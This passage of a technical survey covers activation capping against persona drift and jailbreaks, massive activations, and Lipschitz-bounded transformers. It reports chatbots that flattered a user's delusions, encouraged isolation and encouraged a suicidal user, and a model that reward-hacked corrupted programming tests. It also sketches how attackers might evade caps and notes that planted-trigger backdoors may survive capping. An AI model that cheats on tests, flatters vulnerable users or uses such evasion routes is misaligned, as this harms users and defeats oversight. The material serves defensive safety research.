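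The other three involved no jailbreak. In one, a user became convinced that they were awakening Qwen's consciousness. Qwen was cautious at first, but later called the user a pioneer and dismissed their family's concerns. In another, Qwen promised to be a traumatised user's constant companion and encouraged them to withdraw from other people. In the last, Llama came to act as a distressed user's partner and responded with encouragement when the user hinted at suicide. With capping, Qwen stayed measured about AI consciousness, both models steered lonely users towards other people, and Llama treated the suicidal remarks as a sign of serious distress.

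These examples show that capping can prevent severe failures, but not how often it does. The researchers had also used them to confirm their choice of settings, so they are not an independent test. The replayed user messages were fixed, but a real user might have written something different after a more careful answer. Lu and colleagues do not claim that the capped answers were the best way to respond to someone at risk.

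### Attacks that stay above the cap

Lu and colleagues took the 1,100 jailbreaks from an existing collection and did not test attackers who adapted to the cap. As of late 2026, apparently no one has published an adaptive attack on activation capping. Adaptive attackers can succeed far more often than fixed prompts. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, fixed jailbreak templates succeeded against the undefended GPT-OSS-20B 12.2% of the time, compared with 94% for an attacker trained against it.

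As in Mitra's argument about threshold defences, an attacker can avoid the cap by keeping the projection above τ. The cap also would not limit changes at right angles to the axis, and many such changes are possible. The Assistant Axis is one direction, and in ordinary chats even all the directions that separate the 275 roles together accounted for only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variation in activations.

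In the drift experiments, practical how-to questions kept models near the Assistant end, so an attacker could try phrasing a harmful request as a dull technical task. Qwen's conversation about inside information gives this idea some support. After several ordinary explanations, Qwen had returned to the Assistant's usual range without capping. When the user then asked about obtaining a fake passport, it refused in only half of the repeated runs. A position within the usual range evidently does not guarantee a refusal.

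Gradient masking should be less of a problem here than with Activation Boundary Defense. When the cap is active, it blocks gradients along v but leaves them unchanged in every other direction. Attacks such as GCG could therefore still search effectively, and if they failed to break the cap, that would be fairly good evidence of robustness.

Capping might also fail against planted triggers. *Assistant axis detection of persona drift in conditionally misaligned models*, a grant proposal on the research-funding site Manifund, describes calibrating a cap on models that misbehave only when a trigger appears. Its preliminary experiments suggested that capping would not stop the misbehaviour. This is weak evidence because the proposal has no published results, but the failure would be unsurprising if the trigger acted mainly along directions other than the capped one.

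### Costs in ordinary use

Capping is most likely to harm role-play and creative writing. Users often want a model to leave the Assistant persona, for example to write dialogue for a villain or to imitate a rough, ironic narrator. Requests for particular voices were among the messages that moved models away from the Assistant, and the cap limits such movement whether or not the result would be harmful. None of the four benchmarks measures the quality of fiction or role-play, so their stable scores are little evidence that capping preserves it. Qwen still accepted a role with the cap on, which suggests that capping does not prevent role-play altogether.

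Languages other than English present a clearer problem. Yoo and colleagues computed a separate axis for Qwen 3 32B in each of 31 languages, using machine translations of the roles and questions. Cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish (an angle of about 24 degrees) to 0.378 for Swahili (about 68 degrees). Sampling noise explains only a small part of this, since the axes from two separate Swahili runs had a similarity of 0.886 to each other.

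They then compared the model's average activation on default answers in each language with the English cap at layers 46 to 53. Only the English average was above the cap. In the other 30 languages, capping would raise the average activation even when the model was giving its default answers. The average tended to be furthest below the cap in languages with little text on the web, where jailbreaks also succeed most often.

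Yoo and colleagues tested steering, not capping, so they did not measure how much this affects answers. They used a role-playing jailbreak in nine languages, and strong steering towards the Assistant reduced clearly harmful answers from 51.1% to 22.9%. Each language's own axis beat the English axis by only 1.8 percentage points at the mildest setting, and the two performed about equally under strong steering. Translating the calibration data to set a new cap for each language may therefore matter more than finding a new direction.

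Retraining a model could also require recalibrating the cap, because the model's normal range of activations might have changed. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) concludes that claims about a retrained model staying near the Assistant Axis must specify which model's activations the researchers read.

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they turned off Qwen's step-by-step reasoning and tested no frontier models or mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only some of the network. The project's code repository, safety-research's *The Assistant Axis*, also recommends turning reasoning off, and provides cap settings for Qwen and Llama but not Gemma. The researchers note that their simulated users may have behaved differently from real people and that the 275 roles probably miss some kinds of persona. They also doubt that a single straight direction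 can fully capture the Assistant, parts of which may be stored in the model's weights without appearing in its activations.

### Capping other behaviours

Other researchers have since applied the same rule to different directions. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), researchers tried to get models to describe habits they had learned in training, such as switching into French. Strong steering tended to make a model speak French instead of describing the habit, so they tried to stabilise the model with a lower limit on its activations along a direction associated with coherent English.

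A more substantial test concerned reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, gave Qwen3.5-27B programming problems with corrupted tests that it could pass only by cheating. They computed a direction from passages of reasoning in which the model decided to cheat or declined to. Since a high projection now meant cheating, they used an upper limit:

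h ← h − max(0, ⟨h, v⟩ − τ)·v

They capped activations at one layer, on every token of the model's reasoning. The model went from cheating on 27% of problems to cheating on 3% or less, and its ability to solve normal problems did not change significantly. This suggests that capping can work beyond personas, and that one layer is sometimes enough.

However, simpler methods did at least as well. Written instructions against reward hacking reduced cheating to 2%. Adding an optimised vector at every token eliminated it and raised the share of normal problems solved from 75% to 82%. Meek and colleagues expect written instructions to become less reliable in long sessions, when the model may lose track of them. They also value capping because it changes activations less than constant addition does, although the smaller changes did not improve the results in this experiment.

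The directions also transferred to 400 questions outside programming, but the caps did not, because activations had a different range there. Meek and colleagues chose new thresholds using 91 of the questions and tested them on the other 309, so that no question was used for both. Developers may need to recalibrate the caps in this way for each kind of task.

Written reminders may also counter persona drift. ContextEcho describes a single-shot "anchor" that largely restored the intended Assistant tone in all 23 models. Comparing this anchor with capping on the same conversations would show whether access to activations adds any benefit.

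The clearest public use of capping so far is a demonstration of Llama 3.3 70B on Neuronpedia, a website for looking inside language models. Visitors can hold the same conversation with the capped and uncapped versions. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues announced the demonstration in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (2026) and invited people to try to break the capped model, which they described as "not unbreakable of course". No company appears to have announced using activation capping in a commercial chatbot, and Lu and colleagues list production use among the unsolved problems.

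## What is lost when very large activations are removed

A few activations in a trained transformer are far larger than the rest. These massive activations occur on ordinary inputs, and many models stop working without them. Some researchers now argue that they also make networks harder to attack. If so, trimming them with a cap meant to protect a model might instead make it easier to attack.

### A handful of enormous values

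*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls an activation massive if its size exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median at its layer. In LLaMA2-7B, a short sentence produces about 40,000 activations at each layer, of which at most four are massive. The largest is around 2,600, while the median is 0.2. The massive activations always occupy the same two of the 4,096 coordinates, and appear only in the first token and the first full stop or line break. In LLaMA2-13B they occur only in the first token, and in Mixtral-8x7B also in words such as "and" and "of".

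In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations appear abruptly at layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30 of 32. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces this pattern in several Llama and Qwen models. One or two early feed-forward blocks write the huge values into the residual stream. The middle blocks add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller, so the huge ones stay almost unchanged. Near the end, one or more blocks cancel them by writing equally large values with the opposite sign.

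A feed-forward block in these models can produce such values because it multiplies two projections of its input together. For the affected coordinates, the output is approximately

λ(s·x)²

where x is the block's normalised input, s is a fixed direction and λ is a very large number. Few tokens line up with s. The first token does, because it can attend only to itself, so an attention block applies the same linear transformation to it in every prompt. In seven models, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first.

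### Zero or average

Sun, Chen and colleagues tested what very large activations do by changing them once, at the layer where they first appear. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Setting four activations to zero in LLaMA2-7B raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.47 to infinity and lowered its average accuracy on five question-answering tests from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting the same number of median-sized activations to zero did no harm.

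Setting the massive activations to their average values also did almost no harm. Perplexity stayed at 5.47, and accuracy was 68.94%. The averages work because these values hardly depend on the input. Over 100 texts, the largest activation averaged 2,556.8, with a standard deviation of 141, about 5.5% of the mean. Sun, Chen and colleagues concluded that massive activations act as biases, constants that the network needs but cannot store elsewhere.

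Not every model needs its very large activations. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test on a wider range of models. The table shows some of the perplexities they measured on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
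| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

Mistral's result is far worse than random guessing, while OPT's did not change at all. The effect can differ even within one model family. Zeroing these activations raised the perplexity of Gemma-3-4B from 6.88 to 172 but barely affected Gemma-3-12B. Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models would get worse.

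The averages were computed on one collection of text and tested on others, which suggests that a developer could measure them once and reuse them. *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors* (2026) describes a similar method for compressing models, which sets the tokens that carry the huge values to zero before a matrix multiplication and later adds precomputed vectors to restore their effect.

### Attention sinks

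One use of massive activations is to absorb spare attention. In each attention head, the weights that a token gives to itself and to earlier tokens must add up to 1, even when no earlier token is relevant. Models learn to put the spare weight on a token that contributes very little to the result. Researchers call this token, usually the first one, an attention sink.

Normalisation links massive activations to the attention that heads place on the first token. In LLaMA2-7B, the first token's two massive coordinates average about 2,557 and −1,507, and its vector has a root mean square of about 46. Leaving aside the learned multipliers, normalisation therefore reduces these coordinates to roughly 55 and −32, and a typical value of 0.2 to 0.004. Attention blocks then receive almost the same vector whatever the first token is, so a head can learn to direct attention there when it is not needed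 elsewhere.

Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, set three coordinates with massive activations to zero or to their median in every layer of Llama-3-8B. The share of attention going to the first token, the attention sink, fell from 67.5% to 4.9%, and the model's loss, the logarithm of its perplexity, rose from 3.2 to 14.1. In GPT-2 and Pythia-410M, the same change left the sinks in place but raised the loss from 3.8 to 8.3 and from 3.4 to 9.2, respectively. Setting three random coordinates the same way raised the loss by at most 0.18.

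In GPT-2 and Pythia, the coordinates must therefore do more than maintain sinks. However, Li used only eight texts, and fixing the coordinates for every token may have destroyed other information.

Weakening massive activations slightly can even improve a model's test scores. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) took a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and masked the coordinates of the attention blocks' input that normalisation amplifies most. Scores on five tests rose by 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points, and the attention sinks weakened but did not disappear.

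### Training with a cap

In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) clipped the residual stream while training models with 2 billion parameters. Without a cap, the largest activation was about 6,000 and the final loss was 1.964. Training failed early with a cap of 10 or 100. It succeeded with a cap of 1,000, but the loss was 0.006 higher, which raises perplexity by about 0.6%.

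Gated attention made much tighter caps possible. It adds a learned multiplier that scales down an attention head's output directly, so the model relies less on a sink. With gating, a cap of 10 raised the loss by only 0.003 and a cap of 1,000 by 0.001. Qiu and colleagues also found that a similar gate after each normalisation step reduced the largest activation from about 2,800 to 430 while slightly lowering the loss.

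Sun, Canziani and colleagues likewise trained 7-billion-parameter models that worked without very large activations. Normalising each block's output as well as its input reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, and perplexity improved from 10.1 to 9.8. Another variant reduced the maximum to 92, with a perplexity of 10.0. Attention sinks were about as common as before. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites another method with a similar result, in which weakening certain training signals suppressed massive activations but not sinks.

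The two groups got different results when they replaced normalisation with a tanh function, which squashes each coordinate separately. Sun, Canziani and colleagues reached a perplexity of 10.0, while Qiu and colleagues had to train much more slowly and ended with a loss 0.259 higher. At least some of the difficulty of capping activations therefore depends on how developers design and train the model. Some recent models should be easier to cap. Qiu and colleagues found no activation above 38.5 in Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, which uses gated attention.

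### The argument that large activations protect a network

*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, November 2026) proposes another function for massive activations. The argument is geometric and concerns ReLU neurons. A neuron with weights w and bias b is on when w·x + b is positive and off when it is negative. The inputs x where the sum is zero form a flat boundary. A perturbation changes the output linearly if it crosses no boundary, but can change it much less predictably if it crosses many.

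The distance from x to a neuron's boundary is

|w·x + b| / ‖w‖

Suppose the boundary is w·x + b = 0, with w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = 0. The point (1, −0.5) is 0.2 from the boundary, so a perturbation of length 1 can cross it. Raising the first coordinate to 100 increases the distance to 59.6, and the same perturbation is then far too short to reach the boundary.

More generally, let x_k be the dominant coordinate, and suppose that the rest of x is shorter than η|x_k| for some η between 0 and 1. Then x is more than δ away from every boundary in the layer if, for every neuron,

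|x_k| > (δ‖w‖ + |b|) / (|w_k| − η‖w₋ₖ‖)

where w₋ₖ is the neuron's weights without the k-th one. The denominator must be positive, so every neuron needs a large enough weight on the dominant coordinate. In the example, with η = 0.5 and δ = 1, any first coordinate above 5 is enough.

The residual stream carries the large coordinate to later layers, where it has the same effect. But the perturbation can grow by a factor of up to 1 + α per layer, where α is the largest factor by which any layer's weights can stretch a vector. The guarantee then requires a correspondingly larger activation.

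Fahradyan and colleagues counted how many neuron boundaries cut through a small neighbourhood of each input as it passed through the network. They tracked this count during training for several image classifiers and language models. As the largest activations grew, the count fell and robust accuracy rose.

Fahradyan and colleagues then set the largest activations to zero in three trained models and compared this with zeroing the same number of random activations. They attacked the models with AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attack methods, which altered pixels for the image classifier ViT Tiny and token embeddings for the language models. The fourth column gives the percentage of predictions that stayed the same under attack, whether right or wrong. They chose this measure because robust accuracy is hard to interpret when clean accuracy has also fallen.

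| Model | Activations set to zero | Accuracy (%) | Unchanged under attack (%) | Nearby boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Tiny | None | 71.88 | 39.84 | 47.55 |
| ViT Tiny | 4 largest | 59.38 | 21.88 | 61.97 |
| ViT Tiny | 4 random | 71.72 | 38.75 | 47.20 |
| Small GPT | None | 63.48 | 59.38 | 11.65 |
| Small GPT | 4 largest | 25.98 | 1.95 | 43.09 |
| Small GPT | 4 random | 63.67 | 57.30 | 11.62 |
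| Pythia 160M | None | 41.21 | 6.64 | 2,483.28 |
| Pythia 160M | 6 largest | 21.09 | 0.98 | 3,255.83 |
| Pythia 160M | 6 random | 40.55 | 6.05 | 2,517.70 |

Zeroing the largest activations made all three models less accurate and less stable, and brought more boundaries close to their inputs. The effect was greatest in the small GPT, which the researchers had trained on Shakespeare. Pythia was already so fragile that the attack changed over 93% of its predictions even with no activations removed.

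### From zeroing to clipping

Clipping to a calibrated range, as systems that guard against hardware faults do, leaves a massive activation nearly or entirely intact, so these results do not show that clipping would make a model less robust. In LLaMA2-7B, an upper limit of 3,100 would almost never affect the largest activation. A limit of 2,000 would preserve most of it, and the two massive coordinates after normalisation would change from about 55 and −32 to about 51 and −39.

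Fahradyan and colleagues came closest to testing a cap in a small network trained on handwritten digits. They reduced the dominant activation entering the last layer to 66%, 33% and 0% of its value and mapped the boundaries around a few images. The boundaries became denser at each step, which suggests that even partly reducing the activation has an effect. But they did not report how often attacks succeeded at the intermediate steps. Massive activations in this network occurred in different places for different digits, so they carried information about the image, unlike the nearly constant values in LLaMA2.

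The comparison with random activations is also of limited use. A random activation is usually small, so zeroing it barely moves the vector, while zeroing a massive one moves it far. A fairer control would move the vector equally far in another direction. Any damage could make a model less certain of its predictions, and an attacker can more easily change a prediction that the model only slightly prefers. Setting the massive activations to their averages would help separate these explanations, because it keeps the large values but removes their variation.

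Fahradyan and colleagues acknowledge that their theory leaves out attention and normalisation. This is a serious gap for transformers, where normalisation limits how large any coordinate can be when it reaches the neurons. With 4,096 coordinates, the maximum is 64 before the learned multipliers, however large the activation was in the residual stream. When normalised, a massive activation also shrinks all the other coordinates, including any perturbation in them. It might therefore protect a token in a way the theory does not describe, though the token's own content would shrink by the same factor.

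Distance from the boundaries is not enough for robustness. A purely linear classifier has no boundaries, yet small changes to many inputs can add up and change its answer, as they did in the 1,000-neuron example despite the bounded ReLU.

The parallel trends during training are also weak evidence of cause, because longer training could separately produce larger activations, fewer nearby boundaries and better robustness. A better test would be to attack the models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained with different normalisation, which have similar perplexity but much smaller maximum activations. Models trained with a guaranteed limit on their sensitivity would provide another comparison.

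So far, the evidence that removing massive activations harms ordinary performance is much stronger than the evidence that trimming them harms robustness. The clearest danger is a single low cap for a whole layer. Even at its mildest setting in the earlier examples, Activation Boundary Defense keeps every coordinate it changes within 2 of the layer's average. Doing this to LLaMA2-7B's massive activations would be close to zeroing them. The defence hardly affected the quality of Vicuna's answers, so it probably did not change the values that matter most.

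A separate cap for each coordinate avoids this damage but can still be too loose, as some of the limits against hardware faults were. In LLaMA2-7B, the cap on a massive coordinate would have to allow values above 2,500 in the first token, although values at that coordinate are typically thousands of times smaller for most other tokens. Separate limits for the tokens that carry massive activations would be tighter. They could also include a minimum, since a value that normally stays near 2,557 should not fall to 500.

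### Attacks that make large activations smaller

A lower limit might matter because some attacks reduce massive activations. *Robustness Tokens* (Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy, 2025) compared one image with its attacked version in three large vision transformers. In OpenCLIP and DINOv2, the attack greatly reduced the largest activations, which an upper bound would not detect. In DEIT-III, it slightly increased them, mostly in the last few layers. A single image is not enough to show how common either pattern is.

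The same paper proposes a defence that leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains ten extra vectors, called robustness tokens, to accompany each image. The training aims to keep the model's output for a clean image the same and to make its output for an attacked image match the original output for the clean one. About 200 training steps on batches of eight images were enough.

Under attacks limited to 8/255 per pixel, the four sizes of DINOv2 classified at most 0.3% of images correctly without the tokens and between 31.9% and 63.1% with them. Adding the tokens lowered accuracy on clean images by about half a percentage point on average. The results without the tokens also weaken the case that massive activations protect a network, at least against attacks of this strength. Sun, Chen and colleagues had found massive activations in the large version of DINOv2, but its accuracy under attack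 was only 0.3% without the tokens.

The attacker created the images knowing the original model but not the secret tokens, so these attacks were not adaptive. Pulfer and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might train similar tokens just as quickly and use them to design a stronger attack.

The extra tokens brought the attacked image's largest activations back to normal in DINOv2 but seemed to raise them further in OpenCLIP. Resetting massive activations to their usual values might give some of the same protection without the tokens, but Pulfer and colleagues did not test this. Resetting them would be harder than in a language model, because massive activations in vision transformers can appear in different parts of each image. Restoring normal values also cannot fully explain the defence, since the tokens worked in smaller models that have no massive activations.

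## Transformers trained with a guaranteed limit on sensitivity

Instead of limiting how large activations can be, some researchers limit how strongly a network can react to a change in its input. A function f has a Lipschitz bound K if, for every pair of inputs x₁ and x₂,

‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ K × ‖x₁ − x₂‖

With K = 10, an input change of size 0.01 can change the output by at most 0.1. This is a mathematical guarantee, so it holds even against an attacker who knows everything about the defence. However, it is difficult to train a transformer that predicts text well and has a K small enough to be useful.

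Limits on output size and sensitivity are separate. The function f(x) = x + 1,000,000 has enormous outputs, but its Lipschitz bound is 1. A switch that outputs 0 for negative numbers and 1 for all others never exceeds 1, yet it has no Lipschitz bound, because an arbitrarily small change in input can flip it. Similarly, the bounded ReLU's cap limited the output without ruling out a sudden change of label.

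### How sensitivity builds up

A weight matrix stretches some vectors more than others. Its largest stretching factor, called the spectral norm, is also its Lipschitz bound. These bounds multiply when one function feeds into another and add when a network adds two functions.

Residual connections therefore make the overall bound grow quickly with depth. A transformer block adds its output to the stream, so a block with a bound of 1 gives h + block(h) a bound of 2. After twelve such steps, the bound is 2^12 = 4,096. Since each transformer layer contains two blocks, the bound for a twelve-layer model could reach 2^24, or about 17 million.

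A weighted average avoids this growth. With N blocks in the model, each step becomes

((N − 1)/N) × h + (1/N) × block(h)

If the block's bound is 1, the whole step's bound is (N − 1)/N + 1/N = 1, however deep the network is. *LipsFormer* (2023) describes a similar remedy that keeps the full stream and multiplies each block's output by 1/N. If no block's bound exceeds κ, the bound across all the steps then stays below e^κ, or about 2.72 for κ = 1.

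Both remedies need blocks with small bounds. Two matrices that each have a spectral norm of 8 can give a block a bound of 64. With 24 such blocks, the weighted average could enlarge a change 3.6 times at each block and more than 10^13 times overall.

### Why attention has no global bound

A linear layer multiplies every input by the same weights, but in attention the weights on the tokens depend on the input, through the products of queries and keys. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that, because of this dependence, standard attention has no Lipschitz bound over all possible inputs.

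Larger tokens make attention more sensitive, without limit. For example, suppose each token is a single number, and a token with value x attends to two others with values s and −s. If the values are used directly as queries and keys, and we ignore the token's attention to itself, the output is s × tanh(sx). When s is 10, raising x from 0 to 0.01 changes the output by about 1, which is 100 times the input change. When s is 100, the same increase in x changes the output by about 76, or 7,600 times the input change.

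In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) reduced this sensitivity by dividing the query-key products by d, the number of coordinates in a query, instead of the usual √d. Dividing by √d suits vectors that point in random directions, because their products are typically around √d if their coordinates have an average size of 1. But two such vectors that point the same way have a product of d, so for d = 128 the usual scaling gives them a score of 11.3, while dividing by d gives 1.

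The new scaling does not create a global bound by itself. The bound on the attention calculation becomes

max(1, ‖v‖ × max(‖q‖, ‖k‖))

where the three norms are the largest root mean squares of any token's value, query and key vectors. If none exceeds 1, the bound is 1, but if they can all reach 10, it is 100. A guarantee about attention's sensitivity therefore depends on a limit on activation size.

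Normalisation would control the size of activations, but it also amplifies small changes to small vectors. If a vector has a root mean square of 0.001, normalisation enlarges it a thousandfold, along with any small change to it. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, note that layer normalisation's amplification grows without limit as the differences between a token's coordinates shrink to zero. Newhouse and colleagues removed normalisation and limited the weights instead.

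### Keeping weights below a limit

During training, an optimiser repeatedly makes small changes to the weights. Newhouse and colleagues used Muon, an optimiser that keeps the spectral norm of each change at or below the learning rate η. This makes it possible to predict how far a weight matrix can grow. Weight decay, a common technique, shrinks the matrix by a factor of 1 − λη at every step. If its spectral norm is w, growth must stop when

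w × (1 − λη) + η = w

which gives w = 1/λ. With λ = 0.1, a matrix that starts with a norm below 10 can never exceed 10.

The researchers also tested more direct limits. Spectral normalisation scales down the whole matrix, including stretching factors that are already small. Their spectral soft cap mainly reduces the largest factors. It replaces each factor σ with s = σ − ασ³, and then replaces s with s + αs³. With α = 0.1, a factor of 1 falls to 0.973, while a factor of 0.2 hardly changes. At each training step, the method sets α just high enough to cancel the greatest growth that Muon could have caused.

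To compute a bound for the whole model, Newhouse and colleagues first work out how large activations can become. Embeddings start with a root mean square of at most 1. Each block multiplies the size of its input by at most the product of two weight norms, and the weighted average combines the block's output with the incoming stream.

They then follow the sensitivity through the model. If it is L before a block with a bound of B, it becomes

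(1 − α)L + αLB

afterwards, where α is now the block's share of the weighted average. For attention, B comes from the formula above and the activation sizes already computed. For feed-forward blocks, the published formula divides the product of the weight norms by 1.1289. This seems to be a mistake, because the researchers had already scaled the activation function to have a bound of 1. Correcting it would raise a bound of 10 by only about 6%.

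The calculation also needs accurate weight norms. With spectral normalisation, the actual norms exceeded their intended limit by around 10%, so using the intended limit would make the bound too low.

### The cost in accuracy

On a small task, a model with a low bound still predicted well. With 2 million parameters and a bound below 2, it predicted the next character of Shakespeare's text with 60% accuracy. Its loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a published baseline, though the researchers acknowledge that the baseline may not have been carefully tuned.

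The results were much worse for models with 145 million parameters trained on web text. The baseline was a GPT-2-style model that programmers had optimised for training speed. The table includes the team's own version of LipsFormer, in which they limited the weights only at the start of training.

| Model | Limit on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Next-token accuracy (%) | Training tokens (billions) | Largest activation |
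|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | None | 39.4 | 0.7 | 148,480 |
| LipsFormer | At the start only | 10^130 | 30.1 | 0.7 | 61 |
| Spectral normalisation | 1 | 10 | 21.2 | 0.7 | 14 |
| Spectral soft cap | 8 | 10^110 | 36.5 | 0.7 | 292 |
| Spectral normalisation | 16 | 10^264 | 39.5 | 2.8 | 160 |

With a bound of 10, accuracy fell to just over half the baseline's. Matching the baseline's accuracy required four times as much training text and a bound of 10^264, which is an average factor of 10^11 for each of the 24 blocks. Much of this comes from attention, because its bound rises with the square of the activations' size, and the calculation must allow for activations that grow from block to block.

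The activations stayed far below this worst case. On a batch of about 393,000 tokens, the largest activation was 160 in the model with a sensitivity bound of 10^264 and 148,480 in the baseline. The weight limits and the redesigned architecture removed the enormous values without any clipping. The model's real sensitivity may also be far lower than 10^264, but the bound must hold even for inputs the researchers never tried.

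Newhouse and colleagues did not attack either model, so this comparison does not yet test the theory that massive activations protect a network.

### What the bounds guarantee

A Lipschitz bound becomes useful for security when it certifies a radius, a distance within which no change to the input can alter the answer. Brau and colleagues give the formula for ordinary vector lengths:

radius = (highest score − second-highest score) / (K√2)

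The √2 allows for a change that lowers the highest score and raises the runner-up at the same time.

Suppose the two highest scores are 5 and 3. If the sensitivity limit K is 10, the answer cannot change unless the input moves by more than 2/(10√2), or about 0.14. If K is 10^264, that distance shrinks to about 1.4 × 10^−264. A 32-bit number near 1 cannot represent a change smaller than about 10^−8, so the second guarantee is useless in practice.

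The language model with a bound of 10 has a much smaller radius than 0.14, because Newhouse and colleagues measure changes by their root mean square. A GPT-2-style model scores about 50,000 tokens, and the average change across all of them can be small even when two scores change a lot. To account for this, we divide the radius by √50,000, or about 224, which leaves roughly 0.0006.

Each embedding in this model has a root mean square of 1, and replacing a token with an unrelated one changes its embedding by about 1.4. A margin of 2 therefore does not protect against changing even one word. Jiang and colleagues turned refusals into compliance with pushes that were 6% of the usual activation length, which would also be about 100 times too large for that margin to cover.

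A certificate also doesn't guarantee that the answer is right. If a model already complies with a harmful request, the certificate only guarantees that it will still choose the same next token after a small change. Certifying a whole answer would require a large enough margin at every token.

A wide margin without a known bound is weak evidence of robustness. Brau and colleagues illustrate this with one CIFAR-10 image and two networks. An ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, but a change of about 0.07 could flip its answer. A network with a Lipschitz bound of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24, meaning no smaller change could flip its answer.

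### The attack test on small image networks

Newhouse and colleagues tested attacks on two small CIFAR-10 classifiers, each with a single hidden layer. Both classified about 45% of untouched images correctly, but one had a sensitivity bound of 15.2 and the other 7,618.8. As the attacker made larger changes to 2,000 test images, accuracy fell more slowly in the network with the lower bound. That network's confidence in the right answer started lower but also declined more slowly.

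This suggests that lowering the bound can improve robustness without lowering clean accuracy, at least in weak classifiers. But the researchers also used different optimisers, Muon for the more robust network and the widely used AdamW for the other. They did not repeat the test on their language models, so it is unknown whether those models resist attacks better than the baseline.

The choice of optimiser alone may affect robustness. In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared Muon with AdamW and the older method SGD in networks trained on attacked images. The table shows the percentage of images each network classified correctly under attacks that could change each pixel only by a limited amount.

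| Network and images | SGD | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 | 44.1 | 42.5 | 46.7 |
| Vision transformer ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | 31.0 | 12.1 | 30.4 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 22.2 | 7.6 | 19.0 |

Muon beat AdamW in every comparison but beat SGD in only one. AdamW largely failed to train the vision transformer, which reached only 18% accuracy even on clean images, so that comparison overstates Muon's advantage for a well-trained model.

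Yan and colleagues link Muon's results to its limit on each weight update. They describe this limit as a way to prevent sudden growth during training. For their CIFAR-10 experiments, however, the limit guarantees only that a matrix's spectral norm stays below about 2,000, which is far too high for a useful certificate.

*SpecFormer* (2024) reports that directly penalising large spectral norms in the attention layers of vision transformers raised robust accuracy by 2.36% to 8.96% in three comparisons.

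### Limits that developers already use

Many developers limit parts of a transformer to keep training stable. Attention scores can grow until a few attention heads put nearly all their weight on one token, which can make the loss jump or training fail.

Query-key normalisation rescales queries and keys before attention multiplies them. With 128 coordinates and the usual scaling, no attention score can exceed 11.3 before the model applies learned multipliers, which can weaken the limit. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) reports that scores kept growing in a few heads when the model normalised all heads together, and that normalising each head separately stopped the growth.

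Logit soft-capping replaces a score z with c × tanh(z/c), much as Activation Boundary Defense does with coordinates. With c = 30, a score of 10 becomes 9.6 and a score of 100 becomes 29.9. Capping only the model's final scores cannot change which token scores highest, so adding this cap to a trained model would not stop an attack that had already given the wrong token the highest score. Capping attention scores could stop such an attack, because it changes how much information each token contributes.

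MuonClip combines Muon with QK-Clip, which adjusts the weights instead of the scores. Moonshot used it to train its Kimi K2 model. After an update, QK-Clip scales down the query and key weights of any attention head whose largest recent score exceeds a threshold τ. If τ is 100 and a head has reached 400, halving both sets of weights brings the score down to 100. *Motif 3* (2026) describes doing this every ten steps, with τ at 100 for most of the training and 200 for training on long texts.

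QK-Clip does not check scores after training, so an unusual prompt could produce a score above τ, and an attacker could search for such a prompt. The method also does not always keep training stable. *Musec* (2026) reports that MuonClip failed to train two of three small language models at the highest learning rate tested.

Developers can also limit the output of feed-forward blocks, which can grow with the square of a large input. *PowLU* (2026) proposes a function that grows more slowly and reports more stable training in models of 7.9 billion and 124 billion parameters.

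A stricter design puts an upper limit on the gate, the part of the block that controls how much signal passes through. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) reports that models trained with such a limit performed almost as well as ordinary ones. Adding the limit after training did more harm, so a developer who wants it should probably train with it from the start.

Other methods limit the connections between layers or the weights themselves. *mHC* (2025) describes a model with several parallel residual streams, mixed by matrices whose spectral norm is at most 1. Any product of these matrices also has a spectral norm of at most 1, but the blocks between them can still amplify a change. *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere* (2026) reports experiments with weight limits in models of up to 8 billion parameters, far larger than those of Newhouse and colleagues.

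There is little evidence about how these measures affect security. As of late 2026, apparently nobody has published a controlled test of whether query-key normalisation, soft-capping, MuonClip or clamped feed-forward units make a language model harder to attack. The closest work, by Yan and colleagues, tested Muon without the clipping step, and only on image classifiers.

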